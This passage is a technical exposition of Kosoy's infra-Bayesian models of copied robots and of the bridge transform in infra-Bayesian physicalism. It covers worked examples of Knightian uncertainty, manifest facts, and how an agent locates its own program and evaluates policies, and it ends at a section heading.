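A single decision shows why this is harmless. Suppose the worst-case reward of an action *x* is *r*(*x*). Now let Murphy, the imaginary opponent, guess the agent's action first, and pay the agent 1 if the guess is wrong. Murphy wants the reward to be low, so the value of the action becomes

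$$\min\{\,r(x),\,1\,\} = r(x)$$

and the agent's best choice is the same as before. But the hypothesis now contains a prediction of the agent's action, and other parts of the hypothesis can depend on that prediction.

For a population of copied robots, the hypothesis works as follows:

1. Murphy picks a time *n* and guesses the robots' policy up to that time.
2. A simulation runs the population for *n* steps under the guessed policy.
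3. The simulation picks one robot at random from the population at step *n*.
4. The agent then receives that robot's observations one at a time. If it ever acts differently from the guessed policy, it enters Nirvana. It also enters Nirvana after step *n*.

The agent experiences a single history with no copying in it. The effect of later actions on earlier observations comes in through the guess.

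Suppose the agent follows *π*ₐ in the example with three actions and wants to be in *s*₀. If Murphy guesses correctly, about two thirds of the agent's *c* actions lead to *s*₀. If Murphy guesses *π*_b instead, the chance that the first *c* leads to *s*₀ falls to 1/3. But the agent then takes action *a* where Murphy guessed *b*, and receives the maximal reward from then on, so the wrong guess causes at most one bad result for the agent.

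If Nirvana begins after step *n*, Murphy has a reason to choose a large *n*. Kosoy's agents discount the future, so a reward *k* steps ahead counts *γ*ᵏ times as much as one now, with *γ* slightly below 1. If *γ* is 0.99 and Murphy picks *n* = 10, the agent gets the full reward at every step after the tenth, and those steps carry about 90 per cent of the total weight. If *n* is 1,000, the steps in Nirvana carry less than 0.01 per cent.

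The choice of time also removes the inconsistency in the example with one action. The policy does not have to be guessed there, and the probability that the third state is *s*₁ is 1/2, 2/3, 3/5 and so on for different values of *n*. These values all lie between 1/2 and 2/3, so the credal set contains the right distribution for the robots at every step. A Bayesian hypothesis would need a single value, which would be slightly wrong at most steps.

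Kosoy infers that if this hypothesis is learnable, the average robot will learn it when *γ* is close to 1 and the time is late compared with 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 100 steps when *γ* is 0.99. The average utility of the robots alive at such a time should then be at least close to the best value that the hypothesis allows.

That value is a guarantee against Murphy, who picks the worst time. Kosoy thinks it should equal the highest average utility that any policy could achieve in the actual environment, but she says this still needs checking. The calculations for the two small examples are complete. The argument about learning is a sketch that assumes learnability, and the claim that the robots do as well as possible is a conjecture.

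### Ways of counting minds

Kosoy expects the same conclusions to hold if the average over the population counts some robots more than others, whatever the weights, as long as the method of weighting is fixed. She compares different ways of counting minds to "frames of reference" and thinks an agent can be rational in all of them at once.

Suppose the robots follow *π*ₐ until each has performed *c* 100 times, followed each time by *a*. If every robot counts once, a typical robot remembers landing in *s*₀ about 67 times. If instead each of the two copies counts half as much as the original whenever a robot doubles, copying does not change the totals, and a typical robot remembers landing in *s*₀ about 50 times. Robots that remember 67 or more still exist, but together they have less than a thousandth of the weight.

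Both kinds of robot run the same learning program. Those with about 67 results in *s*₀ learn odds of two in three, and those with about 50 learn even odds. Each group's odds are correct under the way of counting that makes that group typical, and no robot had to choose a way of counting first. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, by contrast, each fix a way of counting observers in advance.

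If Kosoy is right, this extends to decisions. Suppose the robots have tried both *a* and *b* for long periods, and *b* again carries its bonus of 0.1. If every robot counts once, typical robots will have records that associate *a* with many more visits to *s*₀, so they will choose *a*. If copies share a weight, typical robots will have found no such connection, so they will choose *b* for the bonus. The average robot does well by either measure, although different robots dominate the two averages.

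This is an attractive answer to disputes about copies, but it needs long records. Sleeping Beauty wakes once or twice and forgets, so she has no frequencies to learn from, and her credence in heads still depends on how she weights her wakings. Adlam's copies, who had to bet on their own numbers as soon as they woke, are in the same position. A learner that has just started also has to act before it has enough data to do without a rule.

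A harder problem is that no weighting of the living robots counts the dead ones. Suppose 1,000 robots can either stay where they are and earn 0.5 each, or walk once under an anvil that crushes nine in ten, after which each survivor earns 1. The survivors remember a reward of 1 and no harm. Walking gives the later robots a higher average utility, although it kills 900 robots and cuts the total reward from 500 to 100. Unlike AIXI, these robots can know exactly what the anvil does, but walking still scores higher by Kosoy's standard.

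This standard is one possible choice. A commenter distinguished "selfish" rewards, which depend on what a typical robot experiences, from "worldly" ones, which could be the sum of what happens to all the robots at each step. Kosoy confirmed that her model uses selfish rewards, averaged for a robot picked at random from a late population. Under a worldly sum, the rewards that the missing robots would have received would count as a loss. The choice between *a* and *b* would also change. Under both policies the population grows by half in each round and *c* sends half of it to *s*₀, so the total number of visits to *s*₀ is the same, and the bonus makes *b* better.

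### Memories as states

The commenter also doubted that copying defeats Bayesian learning. If each robot's state includes its memory, a robot that remembers *s*₀*s*₁ turns into one that remembers *s*₀*s*₁*s*₀ and one that remembers *s*₀*s*₁*s*₁. An ordinary probability calculation then gives the share of robots in each memory state at each step. The answer is 1/2 at step 2 and 2/3 at step 3, which are consistent because they are shares of two different populations.

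Kosoy replied that her robots already remember their histories, so the change adds nothing. If a model may have infinitely many states, any environment can take this form, with whole histories as its states. The commenter's calculation correctly describes the population from outside, but she claims it lacks a Cartesian hypothesis that gives a robot one probability for its next observation.

The commenter then suggested the lottery as a clearer case. A robot gambles until it wins and then copies itself, so its subjective probability of going from gambling to winning is higher than the lottery's odds. This has the same structure as action *c* followed by action *a*. The commenter had also objected that no actual robot is in a position to hold the probabilities Kosoy calculated, but withdrew the objection after realising that it depended on a different kind of reward.

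The commenter's question about memory wiping led further. If every robot remembers its whole history, the model cannot represent a machine that erases memories, although Kosoy had mentioned such machines when she introduced the problem. She agreed that the basic model leaves them out, and outlined a larger one. In it, a policy maps the robot's current memory state to an action, so the robot does not have to trust that its memory is complete or true. The larger model also has a set *S*′ of physical states and a map

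$$p: S' \to \mathbb{N}^S$$

which takes a physical state and returns the number of agents it contains in each of the states in *S*.

In the room with two robots, *p* would take the printout of tiles, wires and voltages and return one robot that sees a lamp and one that sees a wall. It would also have to include a third robot if someone built one, or a copy of the robot's program if a lightning strike happened to leave one running in a nearby machine. Kosoy specifies what *p* means and requires it to agree with the transition rules, but the modeller still has to supply it. A robot that had learned everything about the physics of copying could not use *p* to find its copies unless someone had already told it which arrangements of matter count as robots.

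## The bridge transform, 2021

The central construction of infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), which Kosoy and Appel published in November 2021, is a general rule for deciding which programs a physical world runs. Kosoy's map *p* and the proposal from updateless decision theory both lacked such a rule.

The idea is that a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. A calculator working out 6 × 8 shows 48, and it would show 49 if that were the product. A stone would look the same in both cases. On AXRP, Kosoy added that in intermediate cases, the two outputs lead to different but overlapping probability distributions over what the universe looks like.

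A program's output is a fact of logic, so it is strange to suppose that 6 × 8 might be 49. IBP can make sense of such suppositions because an agent has not worked out every program's output in advance. For a program it has not run, the agent can hold a hypothesis that covers every possible output and describes the physical world under each. The bridge transform turns this hypothesis into a belief about what the physical world determines about the outputs.

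### What a hypothesis contains

IBP starts with a finite set *R* of programs, each of which prints a symbol from a finite alphabet Σ. A computational universe *y* assigns an output to every program, and Γ is the set of all these assignments:

$$\Gamma = \Sigma^R$$

If *R* contains two programs that each print one bit, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. With ten such programs, it has 1,024. Only one member matches what the programs actually print, but a robot that has not run them may not know which.

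Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify them all. Each computational universe assigns them an output anyway. Kosoy considers this harmless because no observation will ever reveal the output, so the agent stays uncertain about it.

The second ingredient is a set Φ of physical states, where a state can also be a whole history of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ. One hypothesis about the robot's room might use bright and dark cells, another voltages, and a third quantum fields. Cartesian hypotheses must all predict the same actions and observations, whereas the hypotheses in IBP have only Γ in common.

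A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. Suppose *R* contains a single program that prints one bit, the robot has not worked out which, and the only physical fact is whether a lamp is lit. Here are two possible hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Lamp if the output is 0 | Lamp if the output is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Display | dark | lit |
| Stuck | dark | dark |

Both hypotheses leave complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, but they differ in whether the lamp depends on it. Neither mentions a camera or an observer.

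### Contributions and worst-case loss

The bridge transform involves deleting some cases from a probability distribution, which leaves probabilities that sum to less than one. Kosoy and Appel therefore work with contributions. A contribution on a finite set *X* is a function

$$\theta: X \to [0,\infty) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{x \in X} \theta(x) \le 1$$

For instance, giving "dark" 0.5 and "lit" 0.3 is a contribution with 0.2 missing. An ordinary probability distribution is a contribution with nothing missing.

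An ultracontribution is a non-empty, closed, convex set of contributions that is downward closed, meaning that if it includes a contribution, it includes every smaller one. To turn a credal set into an ultracontribution, one adds all the contributions below its distributions. A hypothesis in IBP is an ultracontribution on Γ × Φ that includes at least one full probability distribution.

The prefix changes from "infra" to "ultra" because the agent now minimises losses instead of maximising utilities. The value of a loss function *L* under Θ is the worst expected loss in the set:

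$$\Theta(L) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{x} \theta(x)\,L(x)$$

This is the same decision rule as before. Suppose utility *U* lies between 0 and 1 and the loss is *L* = 1 − *U*. Then for any set *M* of probability distributions,

$$\max_{\mu \in M} \mathbb{E}_\mu[L] = 1 - \min_{\mu \in M} \mathbb{E}_\mu[U]$$

so the policy with the smallest worst-case loss also has the largest worst-case utility. If two distributions give expected utilities of 0.4 and 0.7, they give expected losses of 0.6 and 0.3, and the first is the worst case either way.

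The missing probability adds nothing to the sum, so it counts as a loss of 0, or a utility of 1. It works like Nirvana, the state of maximal reward in Kosoy's model of copied robots. As long as losses are not negative, adding the smaller contributions never changes the worst case.

Ultracontributions also let the agent suppose that a program has a particular output. To suppose that it prints 0, the agent keeps only the contributions that give zero probability to its printing 1. Under the display hypothesis, all the remaining probability is on the lamp being dark.

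### Manifest facts

The transform adds a third item to each case. Besides the computational universe *y* and the physical state *x*, it records a set α of computational universes, which are the ones that the physical world leaves possible. Kosoy and Appel call this information the physically manifest facts. With two one-bit programs, α might be any of the following:

| α | What the physical world settles |
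|---|---|
| {00} | Both programs print 0 |
| {00, 01} | The first program prints 0 |
| {00, 11} | The two programs print the same bit |
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing |

Both programs are running in the first row, only the first program in the second, and neither in the last. The third row does not fit any list of running programs, because the world reveals how the outputs are related without revealing either output. Such cases are common, since only nine of the fifteen non-empty subsets of the four computational universes specify which programs are running and what they print.

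A program with more than two possible outputs can also be partly running. For example, if a program prints a digit from 0 to 9 and a lamp lights when the digit is even, a lit lamp leaves five of the ten digits possible.

### The definition

The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of contributions on Γ × 2^Γ × Φ, where 2^Γ is the set of all subsets of Γ. Let el Γ be the set of pairs (*y*, α) in which *y* is a member of α. A contribution *θ* belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

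$$\operatorname{supp}\theta \subseteq \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma \times \Phi$$

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma\times\Phi}\,(s \times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta \in \Theta \quad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

The first condition requires *θ* to give positive probability only to cases in which *y* is in α. The physical world can be consistent with many computational universes, but the correct one must be among them.

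The second condition is a swapping test. To carry it out:

1. Choose any rule *s* that replaces each computational universe with another one or leaves it as it is.
2. In every case (*y*, α, *x*), replace *y* with *s*(*y*), and leave α and *x* alone.
3. Delete the cases in which *s*(*y*) is not in α.
4. Ignore α, and add up the remaining probability of each pair of a computational universe and a physical state.

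The result must be a contribution already in Θ, whichever rule one chose. That is, if the physical world leaves every member of α possible, then replacing one with another without changing the physical state should not produce anything the hypothesis excludes.

Suppose the program prints 0 and the lamp is dark. To test whether α can be {0, 1}, meaning that both outputs are possible, we replace the 0 with a 1 and keep the lamp dark. The stuck hypothesis allows this combination, so α can be {0, 1} and the program may not be running. The display hypothesis excludes it, because the lamp would be lit if the program printed 1. α can then only be {0}, which means the program is running.

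Kosoy and Appel describe the idea as changing the computational universe freely while preserving the facts that physics settles. They say this idea did not originally lead them to the definition, which they justify mostly by its mathematical properties. They did not prove that it is the only definition with those properties, so the case for it depends on whether those are the properties a bridge should have.

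### A noisy lamp

Now suppose that the lamp depends on the program only partly:

| | Dark | Lit |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Here it is

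$$d = \tfrac12\big(|0.8-0.3| + |0.2-0.7|\big) = 0.5$$

Kosoy and Appel show that one can always split two such distributions into a part that does not depend on the program and a part that displays its output perfectly. In this example, half the time the lamp does not depend on the program and is dark with probability 0.6. The other half of the time, it is dark if the output is 0 and lit if the output is 1. The lamp is therefore dark with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8 when the output is 0, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 when the output is 1. No split can make the part that displays the output smaller than *d*.

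The bridge transform arrives at the same split. According to Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.6, the highest probability that any contribution in Br(Θ) gives to the program's not running is

$$1 - d = 0.5$$

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I*, an appendix to the 2021 paper, proves this in two steps. The first is to construct a contribution that reaches the limit. Suppose the output is 0, and divide the probabilities as follows:

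| Lamp | α | Probability | After swapping 0 for 1 | Limit if the output is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark | {0} | 0.5 | deleted | – |
| dark | {0, 1} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| lit | {0, 1} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Without a swap, the probabilities are 0.8 for dark and 0.2 for lit, as the hypothesis requires. After the swap, the first row disappears because 1 is not in {0}. The other two rows are within the limits for an output of 1, so the contribution passes. Only half of the original probability is left after the swap, which is why missing probability has to be acceptable.

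The second step is to show that no contribution can do better. The appendix first rewrites the swapping test as an inequality. For every rule *s* and every function *g* with values between 0 and 1,

$$\sum_{\substack{y,\alpha,x\\ s(y)\in\alpha}} \theta(y,\alpha,x)\,g(s(y),x) \;\le\; \Theta(g)$$

Let *s* turn every output into 1, and let *g* be 1 if the output is 1 and the lamp is dark, and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is then 0.3. The left-hand side includes all the cases with a dark lamp and α = {0, 1}, so their total probability is at most 0.3. If *s* instead turns every output into 0, and *g* is 1 only when the output is 0 and the lamp is lit, then the cases with a lit lamp and α = {0, 1} have a total probability of at most 0.2. The probability that α = {0, 1} is therefore at most 0.5.

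Because it also uses the probabilities, the bridge transform is more informative than a simpler rule that lets α contain every output compatible with the state of the lamp. The appendix proves that α can never contain any other outputs. In the example, both outputs are compatible with both states, so the simpler rule would allow a probability of 1 that the program is not running.

When the sets involved are finite, a small change in Θ leads to only a small change in Br(Θ). This fails if Φ is infinite. Suppose the lamp's brightness is 0 for an output of 0 and 1/*n* for an output of 1. For every *n* the two cases are distinguishable, so the program is certainly running. In the limit the brightness is 0 in both cases, and the program may not be running. The definition treats any difference in Φ as perfectly visible, although no real robot could measure an arbitrarily small difference in brightness.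 Kosoy and Appel call the discontinuity unfortunate and think a weaker form of continuity still holds.

### Why one probability distribution is not enough

One might try to do all this with ordinary probabilities. Suppose the robot thinks that the program is equally likely to print 0 or 1 and that the lamp is stuck. Its single distribution gives a probability of 0.5 to each of these pairs:

| Output | Lamp | Probability |
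|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | 0.5 |
| 1 | dark | 0.5 |

The contribution with α = {0, 1} in both rows fails the test, although we would expect the transform to leave both outputs possible because the lamp does not depend on the output. If we turn every output into 1, the second pair gets probability 1, but the hypothesis allows only 0.5 there.

The same happens with any single distribution *μ*. Suppose *θ* has total probability 1 and gives positive probability to a case (*y*, α, *x*) in which α has another member *y*′. When *s* changes nothing, *θ* must match *μ* to pass the test, so the pair (*y*′, *x*) already has all the probability that *μ* allows. Now let *s* turn *y* into *y*′ and change nothing else. The pair (*y*′, *x*) keeps the probability it had and gains that of (*y*, α, *x*), so it exceeds the limit set by *μ*.

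It follows that α can only be {*y*}, so the physical world determines the output of every program in *R*. A stone would then count as running all of them.

Contributions with missing probability are a partial exception. If we drop the second row of the table and set α = {0, 1} in the first, a swap puts 0.5 on the second pair, which is within the limit. A contribution can therefore still give a probability of 0.5 that the program is not running, but only if it leaves out the other half of the cases. In every contribution that accounts for all the cases, the program is running. With Knightian uncertainty about the output, however, the stuck hypothesis allows a probability of 1 that the program is not running.

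If the robot is certain of a program's output, the physical world always counts as running that program. For example, if a hypothesis allows only 4 as the output of a program that adds 2 and 2, then every member of α must also have the program printing 4. The physical world then counts as running the program, even if nobody has ever added 2 and 2.

This also affects what happens when the robot learns. Suppose it holds the stuck hypothesis and then works out in its head that the program prints 0. Under the transform, the program may not have been running before the discovery but certainly is afterwards, even though the lamp is still stuck. In this example, Φ contains only the lamp, and the transform gives the same answer however the robot learned the output. The change therefore can't be explained by arguing that the robot is part of the physical world and ran the program by doing the calculation.

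The result is also the same whether the robot adds a mathematical fact to its hypothesis before or after applying the transform. If it adds the fact afterwards, it has to remove the computational universes that contradict the fact from both α and its beliefs about *y*.

### Running a program without executing it

The transform considers only how physical states depend on programs' outputs, so a program can count as "running" without being executed. Suppose the hypothesis treats it as certain that a second program always prints the opposite of the first. Whenever the lamp displays the first program's output, the second's can be inferred from it. Both programs then count as running, even if the only computer in the room has never executed the second.

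Kosoy and Appel prove that one can leave such dependent programs out of Γ, apply the transform, and work out their outputs at the end, with the same result as including them from the start. This is mathematically convenient, and it means the answer does not depend on how many redundant programs the designer listed.

Leaving out a non-redundant program can lose information. Suppose the lamp is dark if two programs print the same bit and lit if they print different bits, and the robot has Knightian uncertainty about both programs. If the robot ignores the second program, the lamp could be dark or lit whatever the first one prints, so the first may not be running. If the robot includes the second program in Γ, a dark lamp gives α = {00, 11}. Given that the second program prints 0, only 00 is left, so the first program also prints 0.

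The robot could also treat the second program's output as a physical fact and add it to Φ. In this example, that settles the first program's output too. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows that, in general, including the second program in Γ and then filling in its actual output is at least as informative as treating that output as part of physics, which is at least as informative as ignoring it.

### More detailed descriptions

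A bridge should give compatible answers for two descriptions of the same room when one is more detailed than the other. Kosoy and Appel prove this for two kinds of detail. One is how definite a hypothesis is. If Θ₁ is a subset of Θ₂, and therefore more definite, then Br(Θ₁) is a subset of Br(Θ₂). This means that narrowing one's beliefs about programs and physics never adds new possibilities about which facts are manifest.

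The other kind of detail is a larger set of physical states. In the noisy lamp example, the probability that the program is not running can be as high as 0.5. Suppose a more detailed hypothesis also describes the wire that leads to the lamp. The voltage on the wire always matches the program's output, and the noise arises between the wire and the bulb. Outputs of 0 and 1 then have no physical state in common, so the distance between their distributions is 1 and the program is certainly running.

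If *t* is the function that takes a detailed state and returns the less detailed one, then the general rule is

$$(\mathrm{id}_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma} \times t)_*\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta) \subseteq \mathrm{Br}\big((\mathrm{id}_\Gamma \times t)_*\,\Theta\big)$$

The left side comes from applying the transform to the detailed hypothesis and then dropping the detail, and the right side comes from doing these steps in the opposite order. The left side can be more informative, as it is with the wire, but it never contradicts the right side.

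Suppose the lamp casts a shadow that depends on the program only through the lamp. Adding the shadow to Φ does not change the agent's beliefs about which facts are manifest. A program therefore can't come to count as running just because a hypothesis describes the consequences of the same evidence in more detail.

However, the transform can establish only that a program is running, never that it is not. If α is set to {*y*} in any case, so that the physical world determines everything, a swap either leaves *y* in place or deletes the case. The result is therefore always something that Θ already included, so even the stuck hypothesis allows every program to be running. For the noisy lamp, the probability that the program is running can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and the transform gives no reason to prefer one value to another.

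More generally, the contribution stays in Br(Θ) if α in any of the cases is replaced with a smaller set that still contains *y*. A smaller α only makes the test easier, because more of the swapped cases drop out.

Kosoy explains on AXRP that any description of the universe might leave something out. Quantum fields, for example, could be a rough summary of smaller things that run further programs. An agent that was certain a program was not running would have to retract that conclusion if it discovered the smaller things. The transform would then no longer be consistent between less and more detailed descriptions.

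This is a good reason for caution when a description might be incomplete, but a weaker one in a case like the stuck lamp, where we can stipulate that Φ contains everything there is. The definition has no way to express that stipulation, so it treats a complete description as if it might be incomplete. As a result, an agent that prepares for the worst case cannot usefully prefer that a program not run.

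### Comparing hypotheses with different physics

An agent in IBP needs to weigh many hypotheses that may have nothing physical in common. One might describe cells and another quantum fields, so the agent cannot average their predictions about Φ. But the transform expresses the relevant part of each hypothesis as a belief about *y*, an element of Γ, and α, a subset of Γ. Γ is the same whatever physics the hypothesis describes.

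Because the transform is idempotent, this leaves out nothing that the physical states had determined about programs. If we discard Φ, treat α itself as the physical state, and apply the transform again, the new set of manifest facts cannot be larger than the old one, so the second application adds nothing.

In the noisy lamp example, a case with α = {0} becomes a physical state that can occur only if the program prints 0, so the second transform must also give {0}. A case with α = {0, 1} becomes a state compatible with either output, so the second transform can leave both outputs possible. The limit on the probability that the program does not run is still 0.5.

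The agent must be careful about when it combines its hypotheses. Suppose it knows that the lamp displays the program's output but not which way round:

| Wiring | Output 0 | Output 1 | Allowed pairs (0 = dark, 1 = lit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | dark | lit | 00, 11 |
| Reversed | lit | dark | 01, 10 |

In the last column, the first digit is the output and the second is the lamp's state. Under either wiring, a different output would change the lamp's state, so the program is certainly running. If the agent mixes the two hypotheses half and half before applying the transform, the lamp is lit with probability 1/2 whichever bit the program prints, so the program may not be running.

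The mixture has lost the information because its physical states do not record the wiring. Similarly, if a sender flips or keeps each bit of a message according to a random key, anyone with the key can recover the message, but without the key the bits are noise.

The solution is to keep the key. If each state in the mixture records which wiring it belongs to, mixing first gives the same result as applying the transform first. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat the sets of physical states in different hypotheses as entirely separate. If the agent gives hypothesis Θᵢ a prior weight ζᵢ, its overall belief about computations is

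$$\sum_i \zeta_i\;\mathrm{pr}_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

It applies the transform to each hypothesis, discards the physical states, and only then combines the results.

The two wirings resemble the robot's two options at the start, reading a high voltage as a 1 or as a 0. The transform doesn't require that choice. Each hypothesis already describes how the lamp depends on the output, so the transform identifies the program as running under both wirings without an added rule that a lit lamp stands for a 1.

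But the hypothesis does have to describe how the room's voltages depend on the outputs of programs. The robot's complete printout does not include what the voltages would have been if some program had given a different output. If we combine the printout with Knightian uncertainty about all the programs in *R*, every swap leaves the printout unchanged, as with the stuck lamp, so the transform allows that the room runs no program at all.

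Filan asked Kosoy whether the designer has to specify which physical situations correspond to which programs. Kosoy replied that the agent starts with a simplicity prior that includes many ways physics could depend on programs, as well as hypotheses with no such dependence, and uses evidence to narrow them down. The designer therefore does not have to specify the link, but the agent has to learn it. How hard that is depends on how many bits it takes to describe a room whose voltages vary with a program's output, compared with one whose voltages do not.

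## How a physicalist agent finds itself and chooses

The bridge transform gives the robot a belief about which programs the universe runs, and one of these may be the robot's own program, *G*. *G* takes a history, the record of the robot's actions and observations so far, and returns the robot's next action. If the universe runs *G* on some history, it contains a robot with that history. A physicalist agent therefore looks for itself by asking which histories the universe runs *G* on under each hypothesis.

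Kosoy explained the test to Filan using the example of a red room. The agent takes the history in which it has just seen a red room and supposes first that *G* responds by raising the left hand, then that *G* raises the right hand. If the physical universe differs between the two cases, the universe runs *G* on that history, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent needs its own source code to run the test, and it can get this by quining, a standard technique for writing programs that print themselves.

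The same test determines whether a high voltage on the camera's wire is a 1 or a 0. The robot has observed a 1 if, after the wire goes high, the wheels do what *G* returns for a history that ends in 1, and a 0 if they do what *G* returns for a history that ends in 0. The robot needs no separate rule for the voltage, but its hypothesis has to describe how the wheels depend on *G*.

### Which memories count

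Suppose the robot moves left or right (L or R), reads one binary digit, and moves again. It may have to choose a move after any of five histories: the empty one, L0, L1, R0 and R1. A policy assigns a move to each history, so there are 2⁵ = 32 policies. A complete record, such as L1R, is called a destiny.

If we consider only the programs *G* on these five histories, each computational universe *y* is one of the 32 policies, and the set α contains the policies that are possible given the physical world. Suppose the robot goes left, reads a 1 and goes right, and nothing else in the universe runs *G*. This fixes the output of *G* on the empty history and on L1. The other three outputs are undetermined, so α has 2³ = 8 members.

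Kosoy and Appel count a history *h* as instantiated, relative to *y* and α, if it meets two conditions:

1. At every earlier step in *h*, all the members of α agree that *G* takes the action that *h* records.
2. At least one destiny that begins with *h* is consistent with *y*.

In the example, the first condition holds for the empty history, L0 and L1. R0 and R1 fail it because the robot went left. L0 passes even though the robot read a 1, since the condition concerns only the actions that lead up to a history. The second condition matters when the robot can run other programs on a computer. A history in which this computer outputs 49 for 6 × 8 is inconsistent with a computational universe in which the answer is 48.

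To evaluate a policy *π*, the agent supposes that it follows *π* on the instantiated histories. Writing *Gʸ*(*h*) for the action that *y* assigns to *G* on *h*, the "fair" counterfactual is the set

$$C^{\pi}_{\text{fair}}=\{(y,\alpha)\in \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma : G^{y}(h)=\pi(h)\ \text{for every instantiated } h\}$$

The naive version, which resembles updateless decision theory, requires *Gʸ*(*h*) = *π*(*h*) for every history, whether or not it is instantiated. This requirement makes the agent responsible for copies of itself that have false memories.

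Suppose the robot tests a floor for ten ticks before deciding whether to cross it. In a safe room all ten readings are 1, crossing has a loss of 0, and staying put has a loss of 0.3. In a rigged room all ten readings are 0. A machine there runs *G* once on an invented record of ten 1s and causes a loss of 0.9 if *G* returns "cross". The rooms are equally likely, and the robot has to decide what to do after ten 1s.

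| Policy after ten 1s | Naive expected loss | Fair expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Stay | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60 |

Under the naive rule the robot stays, even though a robot that has really taken ten readings of 1 must be in the safe room. Under the fair rule the invented record is not instantiated, because the machine never ran *G* on the earlier steps. The policy therefore doesn't determine the machine's result, and the worst case is 0.9 whatever the robot decides. The robot treats the machine as outside its control and crosses.

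If the rooms really are equally likely, the naive robot does better, with an expected loss of 0.15 against 0.45. Kosoy and Appel accept the higher loss because a learner has to trust its memory. If any record might be fabricated, no amount of testing would let the robot act on what it has learned.

The fair rule excludes only memories with a missing step or with an action that *G* would not have taken, so a machine that feeds false digits to a simulated robot from the first tick, and runs *G* at every step, still produces an instantiated history. The rule also allows physical interruptions. Filan asked whether a general anaesthetic would break the sequence of steps, and Kosoy replied that it would not, because the record continues from where it stopped.

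Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative. Their one supporting result was that the fair set depends only on what *π* does on histories that *π* could lead to. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 revision of the theory, adds that formal guarantees still require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory.

### Evaluating a policy

The agent's loss *L* is a function of *y* and α, that is, of what programs output and which of these outputs the physical world settles. The agent cannot define its loss on physical states, because each hypothesis has its own set of them. It would need another bridge rule to translate quantum fields, for instance, into the terms in which it defines its goals.

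Let Λ be the agent's overall belief about computations after the bridge transform. If losses are never negative, the loss of a policy is

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi)=\max_{\theta\in\Lambda}\ \sum_{(y,\alpha)\,\in\, C^{\pi}_{\text{fair}}}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

For each policy *π*, the agent keeps only the cases in which it follows *π* and finds the worst expected loss among them. It then chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

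The formula counts the cases it drops as a loss of 0, so the agent must not have a definite probability for its own choice. Suppose it believes it will go left with probability 0.9, at a loss of 0.5, and right with probability 0.1, at a loss of 1. The formula then gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for left and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for right, so the agent picks the worse action because it thought that action unlikely. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about its choice, Λ includes one contribution in which the agent certainly goes left and another in which it certainly goes right. The formula then gives the correct losses, 0.5 and 1.

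It is somewhat circular for a program to choose its own policy, since its source code already determines what it does. Kosoy and Appel expect that *G* could read its own code by quining, search for a policy with close to the lowest possible loss, and then follow it. They also propose measuring how well a given *G* does by the negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy would do at least as well. With logarithms to base 2, a program scores 10 if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well.

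### A selfish robot and its copies

A selfish agent cares only about its own actions and observations, so its loss starts out as a number *L*(*d*) for each destiny *d*. To turn this into a function of *y* and α, Kosoy and Appel first define the experienced histories. These are the records *ha* in which *h* is instantiated and every member of α agrees that *G* responds to *h* with the action *a*. If *X* is the set of these records, the loss is

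$$L_{\text{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{ha\in X}\ \max_{d\text{ begins with }ha} L(d)$$

Each record gets the loss of its worst possible continuation, and the agent's loss is the lowest of these values. Suppose L1R has a loss of 0.2, L0R has 0.7, the worst destiny that begins with L has 0.9, and the worst destiny of all has 1.

| Robots running *G* | Policies left in α | Experienced histories | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
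| None | 32 | none | 1 |
| One, which stops after going left | 16 | L | 0.9 |
| One, which reads 1 and goes right | 8 | L, L1R | 0.2 |
| Two, which both read 1 and go right | 8 | L, L1R | 0.2 |
| Two, of which one reads 1 and the other 0, and both go right | 4 | L, L1R, L0R | 0.2 |

The formula is undefined when *X* is empty, so the first row uses the natural convention that this is the worst case. In the second row, the agent assumes the worst about the future that doesn't happen. For a single robot with a full life, the loss is the ordinary loss of its destiny. If there are several robots, the best-off one determines the loss.

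A second robot with the same history changes nothing, because in IBP the universe either runs *G* on a history or does not, perhaps with some probability, and IBP does not define how many times it does so. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking what would count as two copies of a program. Two servers in separate rooms might count, but it is less clear whether two servers side by side would, or one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. A computer with thicker wires does not seem to contain more copies.

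This changes the question of which of the two robots in the room is "our" robot. If a 1 stands for a high voltage, the robot facing the lamp records 001001 and the one facing the wall records 000000. Their histories are the same for the first two ticks, and IBP does not distinguish between them. At the third tick the universe runs *G* on both continuations. The agent can plan for each continuation, but IBP does not assign a probability to the next digit being a 1, so it avoids the dispute over self-locating credences.

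The best-off rule weighs the two robots' interests rather crudely. Suppose going left gives the lamp-side robot 3 units of charge and the other none, while going right gives each robot 2 units. A selfish physicalist goes left, because only the best result counts. Kosoy and Appel call their definition somewhat arbitrary, and the 2025 revision permits other ways of combining the copies.

### Existence as evidence

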